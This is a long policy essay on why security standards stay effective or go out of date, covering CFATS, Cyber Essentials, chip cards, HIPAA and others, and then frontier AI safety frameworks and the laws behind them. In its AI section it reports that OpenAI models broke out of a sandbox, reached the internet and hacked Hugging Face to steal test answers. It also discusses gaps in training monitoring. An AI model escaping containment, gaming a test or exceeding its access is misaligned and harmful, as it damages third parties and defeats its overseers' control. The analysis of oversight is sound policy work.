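Each plan had to meet up to 18 outcome-based standards, and facilities could choose any measures that DHS accepted. The cybersecurity standard required them to "deter cyber sabotage", which includes keeping intruders out of the systems that control chemical processes. Nobody can count the attacks that a plant has deterred, so inspectors judged the plan and whether staff were carrying it out. CFATS was written as an outcome-based regulation, but for cybersecurity it worked much more like a management-based standard.

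Inspectors did not try to break into a plant's network, because a test that went wrong could disrupt a chemical process. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked, but a facility could refuse and offer more documents instead if it decided that the demonstration would violate its own policies. DHS estimated that about 4 per cent of facilities, or some 130, relied heavily on networked systems to control their chemicals or security. These facilities needed help from one of DHS's two specialist analysts.

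Without a measurable outcome or testing, facilities and inspectors both relied on DHS's guidance. It gave examples of measures a facility might take and targets that could count as compliance, and inspectors used it, among other documents, to judge plans. It was not binding, but a plant manager who wanted approval had good reason to treat the examples as a checklist, so the guidance brought back some of the prescription that DHS had left out of the rule.

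DHS published the guidance in May 2009 and said that periodic updates were likely. GAO found in 2020 that DHS had neither updated nor reviewed it since, and had no process for doing so. By then cloud computing had spread, NIST had issued its widely used cybersecurity framework, and many plants had connected their control systems to their office networks. DHS had written newer handbooks for its inspectors, but these weren't designed to help facilities choose their safeguards.

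GAO showed that the guidance was old, but not that plants were less safe. DHS had compared it with NIST's framework in 2014 and found no significant gaps, though it noted some possible improvements, such as protecting removable media and controlling changes to system settings. A second comparison in 2015 found a few more potential gaps. The guidance was therefore only moderately out of date by then, but DHS left it unchanged for at least five more years despite having a list of possible improvements.

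GAO also interviewed five industry associations. Three thought the guidance gave facilities a useful baseline. Two said it had become less relevant to their larger members, which had adopted newer standards that matched or exceeded it. One of these two added that smaller companies probably still found it useful. If so, the old guidance mattered most to smaller companies, which were the least able to notice its gaps.

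The rule's flexibility may even have made this neglect easier. A prescriptive standard that omits cloud services leads to arguments with auditors and complaints from customers. But nobody at DHS had to defend the instruction to "deter cyber sabotage", because wording that general doesn't look out of date.

### The end of CFATS

After the audit, DHS approved a process, as GAO had asked, for telling facilities immediately about new vulnerabilities, updating the guidance every quarter and reviewing major documents over the longer term. But the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, and Mitch and colleagues note that DHS can no longer enforce the standards. GAO closed its other five recommendations, on training and staffing, as no longer valid.

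CFATS had a built-in expiry date. Congress renewed the programme for four years in 2014 and for another 15 months in 2019, and further extensions carried it to 2023. An expiry date can trigger revision by making lawmakers look at a programme again, but it is dangerous if they can't agree. A firm whose Cyber Essentials certificate expires has to meet the latest requirements to renew it, whereas the chemical plants had no CFATS requirements left to meet, not even the ones that still made sense. HIPAA's 2003 rule has no expiry date, so it will stay in force until HHS replaces it.

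DHS also had little evidence of outcomes with which to defend the programme. In 2018, GAO recommended that DHS track how much the security measures reduced plants' vulnerability, but the recommendation was still open in April 2020. Even a rough measure, such as the share of serious weaknesses that facilities fixed between inspections, would have given Congress some evidence to weigh against the cost.

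The danger that led to the programme remains. In 2025, 89 million people lived or worked near an American facility with high-risk chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. GAO now wants DHS to offer facilities voluntary ways to have their staff checked for terrorist ties.

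## What separated the standards that worked from those that went out of date

Three of the seven cases have reasonable evidence that the standard reduced harm, or at least shortened the time that known flaws stayed open. They are Cyber Essentials, chip payment cards and the federal patching deadlines. The other four went at least partly out of date or have little evidence that they worked. Hospitals and chemical plants have separate rows in the table because different rules covered them.

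| Standard | What it prescribes | Outcome evidence | Who checks | Who pays for failure | How often the text changes | Are old rules withdrawn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Essentials | Five basic controls | Moderate: far fewer insurance claims, but no published claim counts | Assessor reads a questionnaire, or tests a sample for the Plus level | The firm and its insurer | Every year | Yes, certificates last a year |
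| Chip cards | A new code for each payment | Strong in Britain, mixed in the United States | The payment record | Whichever side has the weaker equipment | Rarely, though keys and ciphers change | Slowly, as cards expire; the stripe remains |
| Federal patching | Repairs within set days | Good on repair times, none on break-ins | DHS scans; agencies report the rest | The agency, in reputation only | Deadlines every few years, the list up to daily | Yes |
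| PCI DSS | Twelve detailed requirements | Weak and partly circular | Assessor or scanner that the merchant chooses | The merchant, after a breach | 11 updates since 2004 | Yes, old versions retire |
| Password rules | Regular changes and symbols | Experiments count against both rules | Auditors and customers | Staff, in wasted time | 2004, 2006, 2017 and 2025 | Only in NIST's own text |
| FIPS 140 and Common Criteria | A laboratory test of one fixed version | Weak | Laboratory that the vendor chooses, then usually a government reviewer | Mostly the customer | Rarely, though algorithms have end dates | Partly |
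| HIPAA | A risk assessment and "reasonable" safeguards | Breach counts that are hard to interpret | A regulator, very rarely | Patients, and sometimes the hospital | Hardly at all since 2003 | No |
| CFATS | A plan that meets 18 outcome-based standards | None | DHS inspectors | The plant and its neighbours | Guidance unchanged from 2009 to at least 2020 | No, until the whole scheme lapsed |

### Prescription is not the dividing line

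All three standards that worked are prescriptive. But PCI DSS, FIPS 140 and the password rules are prescriptive too, and the two most flexible schemes, HIPAA and CFATS, did no better than they did. The sample has too few flexible schemes to show that prescription works better, but prescription clearly isn't what makes a security standard go out of date.

Mitch and colleagues think prescriptive rules suit industries in which firms work in similar ways, such as payment cards. Yet there is little evidence that PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, works.

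*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of precise and general legal wording. A rule settles in advance what people must do, such as fixing a flaw within 15 days. A standard, which has a narrower meaning here than in security, leaves a judge or inspector to decide afterwards whether somebody did enough, as HIPAA's "reasonable and appropriate" does. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

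Whether detailed or general wording is better therefore depends a good deal on how many organisations have to interpret it. Suppose that a detailed security rule costs £2 million to write, and that general wording leads each organisation to pay £500 once for advice on what it means. For the 3,300 plants under CFATS, the advice would cost £1.65 million in total, so general wording would be slightly cheaper. For the roughly 46,000 organisations that get a Cyber Essentials certificate each year, it would cost £23 million. Rewriting the detailed rule every year for a decade would cost the government less, at £20 million.

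The £500 figure is hypothetical but not excessive. Firms with fewer than ten staff told Pye Tait that they spent an average of £1,894 on getting certified and putting the controls in place.

On the same assumptions, advising the more than one million organisations covered by HIPAA would cost over £500 million. HIPAA is nevertheless worded in general terms, and Mitch and colleagues report that smaller health care providers struggled with the risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. This may partly explain why auditors found so few proper assessments.

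Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is settled in advance. A single 15-day deadline is simple, but it makes agencies rush to fix some flaws that hardly matter. CISA's 2026 directive instead uses four questions to set a deadline that fits the system better. It is still a rule in Kaplow's sense, because an agency can work out its deadline before it acts.

### Seven criteria

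Comparing the cases suggests seven criteria for a standard that keeps up with changing threats:

1. The rule blocks something that attackers can't cheaply replace.
2. Somebody who loses money or standing when the standard fails measures the outcomes.
3. The part that needs to change is separate from the lasting duty, and has a revision trigger.
4. When a rule goes out of date, it disappears everywhere that people copied it.
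5. Checks test the live system, and the organisation being tested doesn't control the tester.
6. Fixing a flaw never puts an organisation out of compliance.
7. The organisations bound by the rule can't loosen it alone.

The chip card requirement is the best example of a rule that attackers can't easily get around, because they can't extract the key from the chip. The rule requiring symbols in passwords did little to slow attackers, who could guess where people would put the symbols. Patching deadlines fall in between, because an attacker who finds one flaw fixed can look for another.

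The effect of chip cards on fraud was also well measured, because banks were paying for the fraud and so counted it by type every year. Nobody had the same incentive to measure the effect of CFATS, because much of the harm from an attack on a chemical plant would have fallen on the neighbours.

CISA's list of exploited flaws is the clearest case of separating what changes from what stays, because CISA can update the list without changing the duty to fix the flaws on it. Cyber Essentials similarly keeps five lasting control areas and changes its question set. According to IASME, the scheme's annual review also draws on findings from breach investigations, which Government Technology's account of the review omits. CFATS also kept its guidance separate from its regulation, so DHS could have rewritten the guidance without changing the regulation, but nothing required DHS to do so.

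Copies of a standard are easiest to deal with if they expire, as Cyber Essentials certificates do. The old password rules, however, remained in contracts and default settings that NIST couldn't change.

### Why agencies leave old rules alone

Setting a date for revision may not be enough if revising the text is difficult. McGarity argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that American rulemaking required so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews that agencies were looking for ways around it. He told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013) that an agency that has been through the process once "has every incentive to leave well enough alone".

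The Environmental Protection Agency must re-examine its national air quality standards every five years, but according to McGarity, it has rarely finished unless a lawsuit forced it to. By the time it completes one revision, the next review is already well under way. New workplace safety standards can take 10 to 12 years, according to speakers at a workshop described in *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023).

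HHS has to go through rulemaking to change HIPAA. Cyber Essentials can be updated without rulemaking because it isn't a regulation, and CISA can update its directives without it because they bind only federal agencies. It therefore makes sense to put the parts of a standard that are likely to change somewhere its keeper can edit them without a new regulation.

McGarity sees a drawback in relying on guidance documents. They usually get no public comment, and fairly junior officials can write them, so companies may hesitate to base investments on them. CISA reduces this problem by publishing the conditions a flaw must meet to get on its list.

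Other researchers doubt that the problem is as serious as McGarity thinks. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined how many regulations federal agencies issued between 1950 and 1990, and how quickly, and found fairly weak evidence of ossification. An earlier study of 150 environmental rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

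*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) objected to the Yackees' data and the period they chose. The period matters because McGarity says rulemaking became more burdensome during the 1980s and 1990s, and the data stop in 1990. McGarity concedes that rulemaking works reasonably well for minor rules, such as the hundreds of pesticide limits and similar approvals that the environmental agency issues every year. His complaint is about rules that firms will spend heavily to fight.

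The most useful evidence comes from *Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues, including McGarity. They traced 183 rules from three agencies and found 462 later revisions, about 2.5 per rule. The agencies revised most of the rules at least once although no formal review required it, and regulated parties drove many of the changes.

These findings are easier to reconcile if agencies mostly revise a rule when somebody complains. Firms have good reason to complain about rules that are too strict, but little reason to complain about rules that are too lax. Agencies would therefore tend to correct strict rules and neglect lax ones, such as the chemical plants' old guidance. If so, frequent revision is poor evidence that a standard is keeping up with attackers.

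### Checks, fixes and exemptions

The clearest contrast in independent checking is between DHS, which scans federal agencies itself, and PCI DSS, under which merchants buy their own scans. Firms can get around even a live test such as Cyber Essentials Plus. IASME's audits found that a small number of organisations, after failing on missing updates, had installed them only on the devices in the assessor's sample, then passed the retest while their other machines stayed exposed. Under the April 2026 rules, the assessor also tests a new random sample, and an organisation that fails a second time loses its basic certificate too. If a firm has updated only half of its 200 laptops, the chance that ten picked at random are all updated is less than one in a thousand.

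Cyber Essentials also rewards firms for fixing flaws. A firm that takes more than 14 days to install a critical or high-risk update now fails automatically. Under FIPS 140, by contrast, installing a fix can leave a customer with an unvalidated product. Slow approval can also push customers out of a scheme. Mitch and colleagues report that delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use cloud services it had not approved.

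HIPAA comes closest to letting organisations loosen their own rules, because audits are so rare that a hospital's decision not to encrypt is usually final. Cyber Essentials does not give organisations that choice, and it became stricter when firms found a way around the sample test.

### Marking the schemes

The marks below are judgements, and someone else might mark several of them differently. "Partly" means that a scheme meets half of a criterion or meets it only in some settings. The first mark for chip cards applies to Britain.

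| Criterion | Cyber Essentials | Chip cards | Federal patching | PCI DSS | Password rules | FIPS 140 | HIPAA | CFATS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard for attackers to replace | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| A loser measures outcomes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Changeable part with a trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
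| Old rules disappear | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Independent live checks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fixes never cost compliance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No loosening alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three standards that worked fail no criterion outright, while each of the other five schemes fails at least one. Having a separate, changeable part with a trigger is the only criterion rated "Yes" for all three successes and for none of the others.

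The criteria on fixes and on loosening are much less useful for telling the standards that worked from those that went out of date. The password rules and FIPS 140 fell behind even though they couldn't be loosened. The conflict between making fixes and staying compliant explains a lot about FIPS 140's problems but very little about those of HIPAA or CFATS. A standard that misses either criterion can fail for that reason, but one that meets both can still go out of date.

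### PCI DSS and American chip cards

PCI DSS is hard to classify as a standard that worked or one that went out of date. The council has updated it 11 times, yet it has done less well than the chip card, whose central mechanism has stayed the same for two decades. Frequent revision alone therefore does not explain success. The chip's mechanism could stay fixed because attackers had not found a cheap way to copy it, and the keys and ciphers around it could change.

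PCI DSS gets a "No" only for measuring outcomes, and a generous assessor could change that to "Partly" because the card networks hold much of the data. PCI DSS and the patching deadlines would then differ mainly in the list of exploited flaws and in who does the scanning, which is a smaller difference than the labels "worked" and "went out of date" suggest.

The chip card standard seems to have worked much less well in the United States. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, Hayashi (2025) studied debit cards on networks that approve and settle payments with separate messages. On these networks, the rate of counterfeit fraud has not fallen since chip cards arrived, and the rate of fraud with lost or stolen cards has risen.

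Visa, however, reported a 76 per cent drop in counterfeit fraud at shops that accept chips, according to Commerce Bank's *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud*. The two findings cover different payments, but both could be true even if they covered the same ones. If fraud fell by 76 per cent at shops with chip terminals and rose by the same amount at other shops, the total would be unchanged.

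The magnetic stripe is probably a large part of the explanation. American cards still have one, and according to an article from the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, thieves can still copy it and use the clone in a shop. The chip was hard to copy, but criminals could copy the stripe instead. British cards had the same weakness until enough other countries stopped accepting the stripe.

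The article also found little sign that fraud moved online straight after the change. On single-message networks, remote fraud rose by more than 6 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before chips were widely used. It rose by less than 3 cents in the next two years and then fell. The article suggests that criminals had less reason to move while the old fraud still worked, so a lack of displacement can be a sign that the old fraud is continuing.

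The liability shift moved the cost of fraud. Another Kansas City Fed study found that shops' loss rate on in-person payments with a signature rose sixfold. Hayashi found that banks' loss rates on in-person fraud fell while those of merchants and cardholders rose. Banks decide whether the cards they issue carry a stripe, and they may have felt less need to remove it once their own losses had fallen. If so, the losses from a failed standard need to fall on whoever can fix the weakness.

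### Were the successful standards just solving easier problems?

Perhaps the criteria hardly matter, and three standards worked because they addressed the easiest problems. There are good reasons to think so. Chip cards had to stop one kind of fraud. Patching deadlines mostly ask agencies to install updates that suppliers have already written, and Cyber Essentials doesn't try to stop targeted attacks. HIPAA, by contrast, has to protect hospitals against every kind of attacker. There is no good evidence that any of the eight schemes succeeded against a broad threat from skilled attackers.

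But some easy problems went unsolved for years. Dropping regular password changes would have cost organisations almost nothing, yet NIST didn't prohibit them until 2025. Some scanning services also certified a shop despite faults they had already found, and a hard problem wasn't the reason. In this sample, an easy problem looks necessary for a standard to succeed, but not sufficient.

Designers can also make the problem easier. The officials behind Cyber Essentials did so by considering only one type of attack. HHS could likewise have required a short list of controls against stolen passwords and left the rest of hospital security to risk assessment.

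### Few cases and uneven data

Seven criteria, each either met or not met, allow 128 combinations, and there are only eight schemes to test the criteria on. Some set of seven criteria would therefore have fitted almost any result. Hindsight makes a good fit even more likely, because anyone who already knows which standards worked will tend to score those standards generously.

CISA's new directive allows a fairer test, since agencies don't have to start meeting its deadlines until 7 December 2026. If independent checks matter as much as they seem to, agencies should be quicker to repair flaws that CISA can scan for than flaws they report on themselves. The comparison should cover only flaws with the same deadline, because the shortest deadlines apply mainly to systems that outsiders can reach.

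The outcome evidence is also much better for some schemes than for others, partly because of the criteria. Banks counted fraud because they were paying for it, so there are two decades of loss figures for chip cards, whereas nobody would know if CFATS had prevented an attack on a chemical plant. Success can't be shown without measuring outcomes, so the criterion on measurement favoured standards that already looked successful. The verdicts on HIPAA and CFATS rest on old texts and limited audits, and either scheme may have prevented more harm than anyone recorded.

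## Frontier AI safety frameworks and the laws behind them

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Unlike chip cards, these frameworks have no long record of outcomes, but in 2026 some began to have downsides for the companies that wrote them.

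### How a framework works

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI tests its models for this during development and before release. A group of senior staff then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. A High model must have strong security controls, and OpenAI can't release it without safeguards against misuse.

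The next level is "Critical". In biology, a model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Its rules for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are similar.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from dangerous capability levels, and in April 2026 the company added a new type, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain fields. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

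Anthropic's early policies listed specific safeguards for each of its numbered AI Safety Levels. By July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It now recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, a partly prescriptive standard has become a management-based one, the reverse of the change HHS proposed for hospitals. Anthropic has a fair case, since nobody yet knows which controls future models will need. But Coglianese and Lazer favour management-based rules only where a regulator can make sure that firms plan seriously.

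It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

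Companies set different thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for "several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before a model met the speed test. OpenAI doesn't define "several". Seven months at five times the 2024 speed would produce 35 months of progress, which roughly matches that estimate, but three months would produce only 15.

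Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways: its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that the second condition refers to the overall pace, so AI tools that made research twice as fast would not meet it if other sources of progress declined by the same amount.

### What the laws require

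California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require large developers to have a framework and publish at least a summary of it. The EU code is voluntary, but it spells out duties in the AI Act that are mandatory. None of the three contains a list of safeguards like the five in Cyber Essentials, and developers still choose most of their safeguards themselves.

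| | California | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Regular reports to government | Summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months | Safety and security report on each covered model |
| Outside checks | None required, but the developer must describe any it uses | Independent evaluators in most cases |
| Training operations that bring a model under the rules | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
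| Who can change that number | The state legislature | The European Commission |

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This legal definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has sections on manipulation and on losing control of a model.

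California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, close to a year of PCI DSS's highest monthly fines, for failing to follow its compliance framework. But OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In its California framework, OpenAI instead says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, so breaking the stronger promise might not break the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise less in the legally binding document.

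### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Both laws define which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can count it before anyone tests the model. But developers keep getting more capability from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year, and Anthropic's policy uses a threefold gain in an illustration. The table shows the number of operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

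| | Sixfold gain a year | Threefold gain a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Within a year, a developer could therefore build a model that matches today's largest covered models but stays below California's threshold. Such a model would fall below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months at the faster rate, or 25 months at the slower one.

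The threshold of 10^26 operations has already begun to go out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold already misses some of the models the law was written for, though it won't become useless at once, because developers can still use more computation to train their largest models.

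The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it, though a state department must recommend changes every year from 2027. CISA's list of exploited flaws is a better design because the agency can update it in a day. But if California divided its threshold by six every year, the law would soon cover models that small firms train and that nobody considers dangerous.

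The main alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national rules in the United States based on capability. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and OpenAI's own thresholds already work this way. But such rules have the same ambiguity that Anthropic found in its biology tests.

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a single, easily computed number for how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

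Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to break into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, the skill that perplexity measures. The old rule requiring symbols in passwords was just as easy to game.

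### OpenAI's first Critical model

In July 2026, two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a locked-down test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

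A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought the models had met the threshold on a plain reading. But he conceded that the severity wording left room for dispute, since the flaws they used may not have been of the most serious kind. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had met the threshold.

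On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

The framework clearly had some effect. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. These steps are expensive for a company competing with other developers, though OpenAI attributes them to the Hugging Face attack as well as to Astra's test results.

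But OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. That may well comply with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI itself has "specified" sufficient safeguards. The company also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The framework had therefore been in force for more than a year with a sizeable gap in one of the most important safeguards against such an escape.

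An earlier dispute shows how much depends on a framework's wording. In February, experts said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required against a model working against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that it needed these only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The framework's table includes the condition "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in the column describing the risk, but not in the column listing the safeguards. Both readings are possible, and OpenAI chose the one that required fewer safeguards.

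OpenAI now plans to revise the framework, which dates from April 2025. It took a serious incident to prompt this, much as a confirmed attack triggers an update to CISA's list. It is less clear who will do the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

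Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them, or strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

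Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought that one company could not meet the strictest safeguards alone. RAND describes the highest level of protection against theft of a model as "currently not possible". Anthropic's main argument was that a careful developer that pauses alone leaves AI development to careless ones and loses its ability to do safety research.

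This last argument depends on how much more dangerous other developers would become if a careful one paused. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of catastrophe and two careless ones add 3 points each. If the careful one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from 7 points to 6. The pause would do harm only if the others' combined risk rose by more than a sixth, to above 7 points. That could happen if the careful developer's research and example restrain the others. On the other hand, a pause would be a costly public signal and might make governments act. Nobody has measured either effect.

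Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, worrying that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use it as an excuse. They came to see it more favourably because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular Risk Reports. They also note that the old promise had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, but the next version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old system gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might force a pause.

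Their preference for an honest weak promise over a strong one that the company would break is reasonable, but the change still diluted the policy. Anthropic loosened its own rule as the burden of complying approached, and wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The competitive pressure was real, but there is usually a real reason for dilution. The PCI council also had a defensible reason for exempting small shops from its rules on payment-page scripts.

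There were smaller cases too. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI changed its earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

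However, in April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to demand an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### Applying the seven criteria

The marks below use the same scale as those for the eight older schemes. The marks for the laws are provisional because regulators have had little time to enforce them.

| Criterion | Company frameworks | The laws |
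| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard for attackers to replace | Partly | Partly |
| A loser measures outcomes | No | Partly |
| Changeable part with a trigger | Partly | Partly |
| Old rules disappear | Yes | Yes |
| Independent live checks | Partly | Partly |
| Fixes never cost compliance | Partly | Yes |
| No loosening alone | No | Partly |

A company's safeguards apply only to its own models. If Claude refuses to help someone with a weapon, that person can try another developer's model, much as criminals with cloned cards went to shops without chip terminals. Laws that cover every large developer reduce this problem, except for models below the laws' compute threshold.

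AI has no equivalent of the card-issuing banks, which count the losses. Hugging Face suffered the July attack, but OpenAI held most of the evidence about it. The laws require developers to report serious incidents to governments, which should help, but under OpenAI's governance framework the company first judges whether an incident meets the legal definition.

Anthropic has the best revision triggers of the three companies. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. These updates are separate from the policy, just as CISA's list is separate from its directive. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether a model requires the extra analysis. OpenAI reviews its risk categories "periodically", or when it learns something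 significant. All 12 companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* have a policy on updates, but only nine say how often they will test their models.

Old versions of these frameworks go out of use quickly because each company replaces its own text and the laws refer to the current framework. This is much better than what happened with the copied password rules, but it also means that a weaker promise takes effect as soon as the company publishes it.

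The frameworks have most to learn from the older standards about independent checking. Anthropic must get an outside review only if its trust requests one, or if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. Its own officers, board or trust judge whether the report does so. Anthropic also hires an outsider once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but that review will not cover "substantive outcomes".

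Anthropic's rules on who may review its Risk Reports are stricter than any reviewer rules in PCI DSS. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on business from Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

Google DeepMind says on its safety page that it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". An analysis of the latest version of its safety framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

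OpenAI has moved closer to live testing by hosting, since November 2026, assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. This is more like the DHS scans than a questionnaire, but OpenAI invited the assessors, and neither California's law nor its own published framework requires it to keep them. Mitch and colleagues found that firms comply less without independent checks, which is a good reason for lawmakers to make such access compulsory.

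The criterion on fixes applies in an unusual way. Unlike a FIPS 140 vendor, a developer doesn't risk losing a certificate when it repairs a safeguard. But a developer that tests thoroughly may find that its model has crossed a threshold and face the consequences, while a less thorough competitor can carry on. Anthropic reduced this penalty for honest testing by dropping the pause. OpenAI's framework still has the penalty, although in August the company accepted it because of a result that it had not confirmed but could not rule out.

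No outsider can stop a company from loosening its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. California's law requires developers to publish material changes and explain them, which makes loosening visible but doesn't prevent it. In these respects the frameworks look more like HIPAA than like the federal patching deadlines, though they change far more often than HIPAA does. Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework by July 2026, five of them that year.

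### Measuring success when disasters are rare

The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that a framework works, because a catastrophe might not have happened without it either. Suppose 12 companies run frameworks for three years, or 36 company-years, without a catastrophe. If each company's annual risk were 8 per cent, this would still happen one time in 20, so the record can't rule out a risk that almost everyone would consider intolerable.

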